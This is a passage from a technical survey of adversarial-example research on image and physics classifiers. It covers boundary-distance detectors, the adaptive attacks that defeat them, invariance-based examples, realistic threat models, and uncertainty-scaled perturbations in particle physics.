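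A defender can also measure how close an input is to the boundary by attacking it and seeing how far it has to move. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) proved in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* that this works perfectly, in the limit, against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. For ReLU networks, and under some assumptions about gradients and step sizes, a successful attack converges to a point on the boundary. When the defender then attacks the result, the defender's perturbation is at most eight times as long as the attacker's remaining distance to that point. This remaining distance shrinks to zero as the attacker's search runs longer, while a legitimate image stays some positive distance from the boundary, so the better the attacker minimises the perturbation, the easier the result is to detect.

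In experiments by Rottmann and colleagues, an attacked image needed a smaller second perturbation than a legitimate one in 99.1% of random pairs on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. The defender's attack also nearly always restored the correct label. But their proof assumes that the attacker sets the confidence parameter κ to zero, and so doesn't try to push the image further past the boundary than misclassification requires. They leave larger values of κ to future work and do not claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

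### Voting over a neighbourhood

Noise can also be used to recover an input's correct label instead of flagging the input. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) starts with an experiment on one MNIST image of a zero. Cao and Gong used Carlini and Wagner's attacks to make a network misclassify the image as each of the other nine digits, then sampled 10,000 points around each adversarial image, changing every pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial images, the network labelled the majority of the samples as zero.

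Their *region-based classifier* therefore samples 1,000 points from a small cube around the input and outputs the most common label. They enlarged the cube until the vote became less accurate than the plain classifier on unmodified images, then went back one step. This gave a half-width of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

Such a vote works on real networks because the boundary curves around adversarial points, so random moves tend to lead back to the correct class. If the boundary were flat, more than half of any symmetric neighbourhood around a misclassified point would also lie on the wrong side, and the wrong label would still win. On MNIST, another cause may be that pixel values cannot fall below zero, so the noise can only brighten the black background, which pushes all the samples in a similar direction.

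Cao and Gong then tried several targeted attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates against the vote and how much larger the average perturbation was than against the plain classifier.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, κ = 0 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| An ordinary perturbation, lengthened | 64%, with 100% more distance | 85%, with 180% more distance |
| The ℓ2 attack with one larger κ for all images | 100%, with about 70% more | 100%, with about 100% more |
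| The ℓ2 attack with the best κ for each image | 100%, with 32% more | 100%, with 44% more |

The lengthened attack extends a finished perturbation in a straight line. As the perturbation gets longer, the attack's success rate rises and then falls, because going too far moves the point out of the target class and into another. On CIFAR-10, the most successful version used the ℓ∞ attack.

The last row is the fairest measure of the defence, because an attacker can choose κ separately for each image. By that measure, the defence hinders an attacker less than half as much as the row above suggests. The true effect could be smaller still, because none of these attacks took the vote into account during the search.

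### Attacking the whole neighbourhood

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built an attack for this purpose, called OptMargin. It looks for a point that the network misclassifies even after any of 19 fixed random shifts:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀).

Each of the first 19 penalties ℓᵢ stays positive until the network mislabels the shifted point x′ + vᵢ. The twentieth stays positive until the network mislabels x′ itself. Carlini and Wagner had attacked dropout uncertainty in the same way.

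On samples of 100 images, the vote gave the correct label for 95% of ordinary adversarial points on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. For OptMargin points, it gave the correct label for 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The table compares average ℓ2 distances, converted from the per-pixel averages that He and colleagues report.

| Network | Ordinary attack, κ = 0 | OptMargin | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
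| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.05 | 4.42 | 2.37 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.46 | 4.70 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

As in the linear example, the extra distance needed to survive the shifts hardly depends on how far the attacker already had to go. Adversarial training made the ordinary CIFAR-10 perturbation more than four times as large, but the extra distance stayed about the same, so it fell from 37% of the ordinary distance to 7%. The effects of noise tests and adversarial training on the attacker's distance are therefore additive here.

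The linear model also predicts the size of the effect on CIFAR-10. The component of each random shift perpendicular to the boundary is typically 8/255, or 0.031. The worst of 19 shifts pushes the point back by about 1.8 times as much, so the attacker must place the point about 0.058 past the boundary, close to the measured 0.05 and 0.07. On MNIST the same calculation gives 0.55, a quarter of what OptMargin needed, so the boundary there cannot be flat over the range of the shifts.

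He and colleagues also tested whether OptMargin's points resemble legitimate images when a defender examines a larger region around them. From each image, they searched in up to 1,568 random directions and recorded the distance to the boundary and the class on the other side. Around an ordinary adversarial point, most directions reached the original image's class within a short distance. Around an OptMargin point, the boundary was further away and the neighbouring classes were more varied, but the boundary was still closer than around a legitimate image.

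No single threshold separated the two on MNIST, so the detector was a small network trained on all the distances and neighbouring classes. It distinguished OptMargin points from legitimate images with at least 90.4% accuracy on MNIST and 96.4% on CIFAR-10, using the better of the ordinary and the adversarially trained classifier for each dataset. But on the ordinary MNIST classifier, a network trained only on shallow adversarial points missed 74.1% of OptMargin points.

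A smaller ImageNet experiment, with 100 test images, included a much larger perturbation from the fast gradient sign method. Each row uses a detector trained on the same attack.

| Attack | Average change per pixel value, out of 255 | Legitimate images flagged | Adversarial points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, κ = 0 | 0.13 | 1% | 0% |
| OptMargin | 0.26 | 4% | 3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 7.9 | 39% | 41% |

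The detector did worst on the furthest points, where it was little better than guessing. The fast gradient sign method tends to push points well past the boundary, where their surroundings look more like those of a legitimate image, although the method isn't designed to imitate them. He and colleagues did not attack their own detector, and left open whether an attacker could imitate those surroundings on purpose.

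### Adding a limit on depth

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to catch the deep points as well. They relied on work on concentration of measure, which suggests that natural images lie close to the boundary of some wrong class. A point that is unusually hard to push out of its class would then be suspicious. Their detector combines two kinds of test:

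- The *noise test* adds Gaussian noise and rejects the input if the class probabilities change too much.
- The *step test* attacks the input and rejects it if changing the label takes too many gradient steps. One version aims for a chosen class and another for any different class.

The tests were meant to be hard for an adversarial point to pass together. A point near the boundary can be moved to another class in a few steps, but noise changes its label. If the attacker pushes it far enough past the boundary to keep its label under noise, moving it to another class takes too many steps.

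Measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images seemed to confirm this. When an attack optimised its points to survive noise, they began to pass the noise test after about 100 iterations. At almost the same time, they began to need more steps than legitimate images to leave the class.

Yu and colleagues then attacked the whole detector, with one loss term for fooling the classifier and three for passing the tests. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about 26/255, which often left visible distortion. The table gives detection rates for attacks using the cross-entropy loss, at a 20% false-positive rate in each column.

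| Attack's learning rate | Noise test | Step test, chosen class | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Slow attacks were easier to detect with noise, and fast ones by counting steps. A different loss gave higher detection rates for the full detector, so its lowest detection rate on ImageNet was 49%. At a 10% false positive rate, the lowest was 26%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest was 37% at a 20% false positive rate. Yu and colleagues advised against using the detector on such data, where networks tolerate much less noise and images lie further from the boundary.

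Even if accurate, a 49% detection rate is not much protection. It is the lowest rate for any one setting, and an attacker who tries every setting on each image and keeps whichever point passes could be caught less often. Tramèr's audit put this detector's claimed robust accuracy on ImageNet at only 7%.

A larger perturbation limit helped even attackers who didn't know about the detector. When they used Carlini and Wagner's loss and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, the detector caught 98% of their points at a 5% false positive rate. With a limit of 0.1, it caught 57%.

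### Stopping partway

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined this detector and twelve other defences. They doubted that a search could reduce four loss terms together when only one had an adjustable weight. If the search failed to do so, the dilemma might come from the search rather than the network.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a fault in how the detector counted steps. In standard ℓ∞ PGD, every step uses only the sign of the gradient, so all steps are the same size. The detector instead used the raw gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which nearly vanishes when the network is confident. A confident point could therefore take many tiny steps to leave its class even when the boundary was close. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard sign-based steps.

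Their attack avoids the combined loss altogether:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a deep adversarial point, ignoring the detector.
2. Draw a straight line from this point to the original and test the midpoint.
3. If the midpoint survives noise but takes too many steps to leave its class, move towards the original. If it leaves easily but does not survive noise, move away from the original. Keep halving the interval.
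4. If a point fails both tests, start again from a new deep point.

They had first tried 1,000 evenly spaced points on the line, but this took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own attack on each point. This search also sometimes missed a very narrow range of points that passed.

Binary search, using the budget that Yu and colleagues had chosen, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial points. So almost every image had a point within that budget that satisfied both tests, and the earlier attack had failed to find it.

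Some of the thirteen defences fell less far. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of Yin and colleagues' detector from 30% to 11%. The robust accuracy of a second version, which uses the per-class detectors as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%. Yin and colleagues had trained their detectors against attacks, whereas the noise and step tests were added to an ordinary network.

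### Why the same points pass both tests

On the linear classifier, an attack can pass both tests by stopping at a moderate distance past the boundary. Suppose a detector accepts inputs that are 1 to 5 units from the boundary, where the lower limit stands for the noise test and the upper limit for the step test. The original at (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary, so it passes. An attack that moves it to (−3, −4) goes 6 units past the boundary and fails the step test. But the midpoint between these two points, (0, 0), is 1 unit past the boundary and passes both tests.

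A stricter detector would have the same problem. Moving (3, 4) straight through the boundary to (−1.8, −2.4) changes its score from 20 to −20. The new point is the mirror image of the original, and both are 4 from the boundary, so noise changes their labels equally often and an attack needs the same number of steps to move either across. Any test based only on closeness to the boundary must accept both or reject both. The mirror image is 8 from the original, twice the minimal distance, which is consistent with the factor of two that Tramèr later proved.

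Few attackers would have to double the size of their perturbation, because the lower limit has to be low enough to accept the legitimate inputs closest to the boundary. For an original further away, the detector increases the smallest perturbation by much less than 100%. The upper limit doesn't increase it at all, because an attacker who wants to stay close to the original has no reason to go that far past the boundary.

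Yu and colleagues called it almost paradoxical that natural images are close to a boundary and yet robust to noise. A flat boundary produces both properties when there are many features, as in the noise example from Ford and colleagues. An original point 4σ from the boundary is much closer to it than to its own noisy copies, yet noise almost never changes its label. The same is true of a misclassified point 4σ past the boundary.

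*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites measurements showing that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. A detector might use that curvature. Fawzi (2018) detected very small adversarial perturbations from the geometry of the boundary, without retraining the network, and also estimated the correct label. This works on points barely past the boundary, which an adaptive attacker would avoid.

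An attacker can also produce something like a mirror image without relying on flatness. Tramèr and colleagues describe a *feature adversary* attack, in which the attacker chooses a legitimate image of another class and perturbs the original until its features in some inner layer match that image's. The later layers then receive nearly the same input as they would from a legitimate image, so testing their behaviour gives little evidence of an attack. Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a related detector and suggested trying it on the noise and step tests too.

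An attacker can easily double the distance on an ordinary network. OptMargin needed about twice the usual perturbation on ImageNet, which was still only a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The test by Yu and colleagues allowed perturbations about a hundred times larger. The extra distance needed to pass a boundary test becomes a real obstacle only after training has moved the boundary outward.

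### Later detectors based on attack effort

The detector in *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also counts attack steps, but it rejects inputs that take too few steps to push into another class, whereas the step test rejects those that take too many.

They first estimated each image's minimal distance to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the estimates averaged 0.385 for legitimate images, 0.274 for images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, and 0.0005 for images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method. Each estimate could take 19 minutes, so the detector uses the number of attack steps as a faster substitute. As the distances would suggest, it did better on Carlini and Wagner's attack, where it ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a legitimate one in 99.8% of random pairs, compared with only 71% for the fast gradient sign method. On a more accurate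 CIFAR-10 network, the figure for the fast gradient sign method was about 90%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get past this detector by pushing the point further past the boundary. They therefore add a separate detector for large perturbations and train the classifier adversarially. They report that adaptive attacks on the combination succeeded 0% of the time, down from 72% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST. The combination makes sense because adversarial training increases the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, and a boundary test can only add to that amount. The 0% figure is harder to believe, because Yu and colleagues had also tested an adaptive attack on a detector with two opposing parts, and a simpler attack then got past it on nearly every image.

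*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) finds that on many adversarially trained networks, the gap between the top two logits is a good guide to the distance from the boundary, so a defender may not need to run an attack to estimate it. Nearly all of the minimally perturbed points had gaps well below the detection threshold, and so did legitimate images close to the boundary. The method flags both because it tests for fragile decisions, whether or not an attacker caused them. Points farther past the boundary would have larger gaps.

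Detectors that do not use boundary distance also have trouble with adaptive attackers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that uses inconsistencies between a network's layers. When an attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 targeted the classifier and detector together, robust accuracy with the detector on its own was only 21–23%, at a 5% false positive rate.

A defender who pairs a boundary test with a separate detector for distant points needs the second detector to withstand attack too. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests such a detector on a related problem, in which the attacker moves a CIFAR-10 image at least a set distance without changing the network's label. The detector scores how unusual the network's internal features are. At an ℓ2 distance of about 12, more than ten times the distances in most CIFAR-10 attacks, it caught every image when the attacker didn't know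 about it. When the attacker added that score to the attack's objective and kept the same minimum distance, the detector caught none.

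## Whether distance from the original measures what matters

Most of the experiments so far count an attack as successful if it stays within a norm budget and the classifier no longer gives the original's label. This assumes that the original's label remains correct everywhere within the budget, and that attackers benefit from keeping their changes small. The first assumption fails when the budget is large enough to let a perturbation turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, because "8" is then the correct label. The second fails for the many attackers who have no reason to stay close to an original.

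### Attacks that change what the image shows

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) tried to build a defence that forces attackers to really change the image's class. They call an attack *deflected* if the resulting image looks to people like the attacker's target class. The classifier's label then matches the one people would give, but a test that uses the original image's label still counts an error.

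Their classifier is a *capsule network*. Its last layer consists of small groups of numbers called capsules, one for each class and several for the background. Each class capsule is a vector whose length indicates how strongly the network detects that class and whose direction encodes details such as the object's pose. The longest class capsule determines the label. A second network then redraws the input from that capsule and the background capsules. For a legitimate 4, the result should look like the same 4. If a tiny perturbation has made the network label a 4 as a 3, the redrawn image is often blurry or still looks like a 4.

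The system rejects an input that fails any of three tests:

- The *global threshold* test measures the ℓ2 distance between the input and the redrawn image, and fails the input if this distance is too large.
- The *local best* test also redraws the input from each losing capsule, and fails the input if one of these images matches it better than the winner's does.
- The *cycle-consistency* test gives the redrawn image back to the classifier, and fails the input if the label changes.

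The third test needs training that rewards the network when the redrawn image gets the same label as the input. Without this training, the test flagged 33% of legitimate CIFAR-10 images.

Qin and colleagues attacked the whole system by splitting each step in two. The first half moves the image towards the target class with ordinary PGD, and the second half lowers a loss built from the tests. They left the local best test out of this loss because including it weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, 28.9% of the attacks fooled the classifier and passed every test. The corresponding rates for adaptive attacks on two earlier detectors were 97.8% and 98.4%.

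The result is modest enough to pass Tramèr's check. The classifier's ordinary error rate was 7.4%, so the figures give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 59% at 8/255. That would imply a classifier with 59% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% reached by the best one in his audit. But the attacks were targeted, and an untargeted attacker would probably succeed more often. Researchers have also repeatedly overestimated their own defences by relying on their own attacks.

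People recruited online labeled 1,500 SVHN images, with five people for each image. The attack budget was 16/255. Some of the images came from attacks on a substitute network that also fooled the defended network and passed its detection tests. All five people chose the attacker's target class for about 70% of these. For attacks on an ordinary convolutional network, the figure was 14.3%. Deflection was less common when the attacker could use the defended network's own gradients, which is the harder case for a defender.

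The 70% applies only to attacks that fooled the real SVHN network and passed three tests. At most 37% of attacks on the substitute fooled the real network, and those that also passed the tests were probably the ones with the clearest features of the target class. The budget of 16/255 was also large, at two thirds of the distance between the closest SVHN training images of different classes, which Yang and colleagues measured as about 24/255.

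The evidence on CIFAR-10 is much weaker. Qin and colleagues show one selected image per class, made with a budget of 25/255, and concede that attacked images from this dataset do not reliably resemble the target class. The images are harder to recognise than the originals, but that doesn't mean they show a different object.

Deflection limits what an attacker can hide. An attacker may still get a system to read house number 30 as 80, but anyone who looks at the submitted image will also see an 80. A detector need not reject such an image, however far it is from the original.

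### Keeping the old label too long

The opposite of an ordinary adversarial example occurs when an image's true class changes but the classifier's label stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call such an input an *invariance-based* adversarial example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

Protecting a classifier against small changes that flip its label can make it miss small changes that alter what people see. Suppose x is an image of a 3, and another image z within distance 0.4 of x looks like an 8 to people. A classifier that labels everything within that distance as a 3 passes the usual robustness test on x but mislabels z. If it correctly labels z as an 8, it fails the test.

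A smaller radius would avoid this conflict, but it may leave out images that should keep the old label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting an image by one pixel. People barely notice the shift, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in every norm. If a shifted 3 is further from x than the 8 is, no radius around x can include the shifted 3 and exclude the 8.

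In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often this happens on MNIST. Their automatic attack uses digits of other classes as a guide and doesn't need access to the network. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

| ℓ∞ budget | How they made the image | Share that people assigned to a new class |
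|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

A network with certified robustness was tested on the images made with a budget of 0.4. For 87% of test images, a proof guaranteed that no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change the network's correct label. The network agreed with people on 63% of the automatically generated images and 12% of those made by hand. When people no longer accept an image's original label, the certificate guarantees an error, because it proves that the network keeps that label.

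A simple classifier shows how a network can be this stable. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so suppose all of them are exactly 0 or 1 and the classifier first rounds each pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. Rounding undoes both changes, so the classifier's label cannot change, but a person sees the new grey line and reads a different digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues trace the problem to features of this general kind, which predict a dataset's labels well and are more robust than the true label.

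Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because datasets don't include most of the altered digits. It can reveal the excessive margins that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli studied, because those make a classifier mislabel images that a test set can contain, namely some from neighbouring classes. Measurements of class separation also use only images in the dataset, so they don't rule out the altered digits either. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so a budget of 0.3 reaches less than halfway between them, but people still assigned more than a fifth of the altered images to a different class.

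This affects how we should read the MNIST results for detectors at a budget of 0.4. Chen and colleagues counted every accepted input with a new label as an error, but if people now read the digit differently, the new label is right. Rejecting an input is reasonable whenever its class has become doubtful, which gives detectors an advantage over classifiers that only keep the original label under larger perturbations. An attack within 0.4 is still a fair test of either if the digit remains clearly recognisable.

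### When people also fail on the attack images

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller, at about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that even this budget changes some images too much for people to recognize them. Their network leads the RobustBench ranking, with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack made it fail on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and the researchers asked three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 to label the perturbed versions.

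An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a clear picture of another class. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

If the raters had correctly classified every image that the network got right, the average person would score 90.46% on the full set. The researchers had separately trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off at about 90%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

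The two 90% figures match, which is suggestive, but both are rough. Three colleagues are a small sample, and they were labelling images that a strong network had already misclassified. Their accuracy averaged about 64% on the perturbed images, about 25% lower than on the unmodified versions. They therefore probably mislabelled more than a tenth of the unmodified images too, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. However, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to confuse people might have lowered their accuracy further.

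Which images are invalid also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and others in which perturbations fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained for robustness. The SVHN labels that Qin and colleagues collected fit this pattern. As defences improve, a larger share of the images still counted as errors may be ones whose correct label has changed, and a fixed test set with the old labels will understate the progress.

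Most of the failures were genuine, since people could recognise 1,902 (72%) of the 2,629 images the classifier got wrong. Invalid images therefore account for less than a third of the gap between 73.71% and 100% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times what they used.

### What attackers are free to do

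Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in 2018 that defence papers rarely explained why an attacker would keep perturbations small. More than fifty papers they examined used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen original and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They compared these rules with what attackers could do in practice, and grouped attackers by what they may submit.

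| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A random original with a change that nobody can notice | They found no convincing case |
| A given original with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems genuine to people | A television advert that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
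| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the attack to work, so they will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, leaving no original to measure distance from.

The standard example of a stop sign with subtle changes is also weak. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also fall over in the wind. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the related point that researchers often study a model alone, while in practice it is one part of a larger system.

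Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. If a fraction p of inputs come from attackers, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · ordinary accuracy + p · robust accuracy.

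On the CIFAR-10 figures from RobustBench, the 2018 network from Madry and colleagues is more accurate overall than the undefended one only if attackers send more than about 15% of the inputs. For the current leader, the threshold is about 1.5%. That threshold would be higher against the best ordinary classifiers, which are now close to 100% accurate, and about 8% against one that was perfect on unaltered inputs. All of these figures assume that attackers change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and that every error is equally harmful, so they don't cover cases where a single mistake causes great harm.

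The behaviour of real attackers supports much of this criticism. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group from universities and companies, conclude that attackers use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial points a priority. Their evidence includes three case studies from industry, 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors.

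The evidence had not changed much by May 2026, at least for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Such an intruder usually has no access to the deployed model and few chances to query it.

This evidence is limited because case studies are unlikely to include attacks that nobody notices, and because an attacker who computes no gradients may still want a small change. The Boundary Attack finds very small perturbations from labels alone, and Lowd and Meek model a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of using gradients. The evidence therefore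 counts most strongly against the assumptions that attackers know the network and need their changes to be invisible, and less against the idea that attackers have reason to keep their changes small.

### Small perturbations as a test of the worst case

Researchers can also use minimal distance without claiming that attackers care about it. Testing a classifier on new inputs requires correct labels, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a small enough norm limit supplies them automatically, because an image very close to a 3 is still a 3. Nobody has a comparable way to label arbitrary images without asking people. But the invariance results show that at a norm limit of 0.4 on MNIST, copying the original image's label is no longer safe.

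Researchers can also bound the minimal distance from both sides. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, point out that an attack gives an upper bound on it and a certificate gives a lower bound. These bounds hold whatever the attacker's motives. A test based on "any change that looks genuine" has no such bounds, because nobody can search all such changes or prove that none of them works.

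A classifier that fails at a small distance is also vulnerable to most attackers with more freedom. A barely visible change preserves an image's content and still looks genuine, so most of the attackers in the table could use it if they could find it. Passing the small-distance test is much weaker evidence that a classifier is safe from them, because they can also attack in other ways.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the second point on the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within the ℓ∞ limit it was designed to withstand. They changed only background pixels at least a few pixels away from the digit, which left the digit clearly readable but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts and without access to the network.

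These perturbations were so large in every norm that other images at the same distance from the original show different digits. Pushing the boundary outward cannot stop them, because a classifier that kept its label over that whole distance would also give that label to the other digits. A defense needs a different measure of similarity, in which a line through the background counts as a small change and a line that turns a 3 into an 8 counts as a large one.

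Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of the argument and added a separate view. He thinks ordinary test error is also a poor guide to security, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Errors matter more if an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and transfer them between models. The points found by the fast gradient sign method take up no volume in the space of images, so random testing would never find one, but an attacker can produce them at will. He also thinks small-norm research might reveal general weaknesses of neural networks.

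Researchers originally hoped that solving the simple problem of small-norm perturbations would help with other problems. By 2018 the best defences trained classifiers directly against the norm in question, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the benefit did not carry over to other kinds of attack. The ranking of defences also changes with the norm and the value of ε, which is a milder form of the same problem.

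### Distance in units of measurement error

In particle physics, the size of a perturbation can have a meaning that doesn't depend on human perception, because each value recorded for an event has a known or estimated uncertainty. Physicists use neural networks to sort these events, and they worry that a small error in the measurements, or in the simulations used for training, might change a network's decision with no attacker involved.

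Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, measure a perturbation by dividing the change to each value by that value's uncertainty σᵢ:

η = (1/N) · Σᵢ ((x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ)².

Suppose one sensor reads 100 with an uncertainty of 10, and another reads 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Changing either reading by 5 has the same ℓ2 size. In the new measure, changing the first adds 0.25 to the sum, because 5 is half its uncertainty, while changing the second adds 100, because 5 is ten times its uncertainty. The attack will therefore tend to alter the first sensor.

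MiniFool then minimises

η + β · (f(x′) − g)²,

where f is the network's score for its original label, between 0 and 1, g is the score the attack aims for, usually 0, and β is usually 1. This resembles Carlini and Wagner's objective, but it doesn't search for a constant that forces the label to change. If the change is too expensive, the attack leaves the label alone. With these settings, doing nothing costs at most 1. A better solution must therefore have η below 1, which means that the typical change is smaller than one uncertainty. To test larger changes, Flek and colleagues multiply every uncertainty by a factor s and run the attack again.

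Flek and colleagues developed the method for IceCube, an observatory with 5,160 light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024, IceCube reported seven events that looked like tau neutrinos, with 0.5 expected from other sources. One of the networks used for this result separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, using images of the light that each sensor recorded over time. Flek and colleagues set the uncertainty of each non-zero pixel in these images to 10% of its value, which is roughly the experimental uncertainty.

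At s = 1, the attack changed the network's decision on one of the seven events. The other six needed s of about 10, which corresponds to measurement errors of around 100%, larger than the experiment allows. In simulations, electron neutrinos misclassified as tau neutrinos usually changed label at s of about 1 or less, while correctly identified tau neutrinos needed a much larger s. The event that changed at s = 1 is therefore the most likely to be misclassified, which fits the expected background of 0.5 events.

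The distance here helps to judge whether the original label is right, because nobody has chosen the events to mislead the network. It could not do this for image classifiers under attack, because an attacker could push an input deeper into the wrong class until it looked as stable as a legitimate one.

A change within the measurement uncertainty may still be unlikely. Random errors in different pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attack chooses changes whose effects add up. If each of 10,000 pixels changes by its measurement uncertainty, an attack can move the input 100 times as far in its chosen direction as random errors typically would. The test is more relevant to a systematic fault, such as a simulation that is slightly wrong in the same way everywhere.

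The physical meaning also disappears when the uncertainties are unknown. Flek and colleagues tried MiniFool on a network that uses more than 600 input quantities to identify particle jets from the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. They couldn't easily estimate an uncertainty for each quantity, so they scaled them all with a single number. The network's performance began to fall at s = 0.0003, but they note that this value has no physical interpretation.

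*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes another method, which does not restrict how far each event moves. Physicists check simulations by comparing the distribution of each quantity, and the correlations between quantities, with real data. The method therefore limits how much an attack may change these statistics across a whole dataset, while a single event can change a great deal. If one event's energy goes from 10 to 90 and another's from 90 to 10, the distribution of energies stays the same.

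On simulated data from a search for the Higgs boson, the attack changed the network's label for 89% of events on average, with only slight changes to the distributions and correlations. A separately trained detector found most of the altered events. Attacks made on other copies of the network changed the label for about 70% of events, but only 5–8% of events both changed label and passed the detector. These perturbations were therefore small by the measure that experts check but still easy for a network to detect. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, so an adaptive one might do better.

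### Changes that must preserve function

Malware has no natural equivalent of measurement error. The attacker's program has to keep working, and changing one byte can break it while a complete rewrite may not. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a random malicious program and alter only a few of the features that a defender measures. Some malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and generate a new decryption routine for each copy. In slides on attacks that matter in practice, Carlini (2021) lists malware as a setting where perturbations measured by a norm "don't matter".

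The number of features an attacker has to change doesn't show how hard the changes are to make, which weakens one of the earliest results for detectors. Grosse and colleagues found that their outlier class made an attacker change three or four more features of an Android malware app. If the extra changes only add unused entries to a file, they take the attacker almost no effort, but if even one removes something the malware relies on, the attack fails. Counting features has a similar problem in network traffic, where features depend on each other and an intruder often cannot change one without changing several.

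Counting changes makes more sense for spam, where each altered word can make the message less persuasive, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam from their criticism for that reason. They also accept that an imperfect malware classifier can be useful if it relies on features that are expensive to alter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues' 2004 model of a spammer gives each feature its own cost of alteration. A defender who knows those costs can rely on the features that cost the most to change, which increases the attacker's real cost without making the perturbation any larger in a standard norm.
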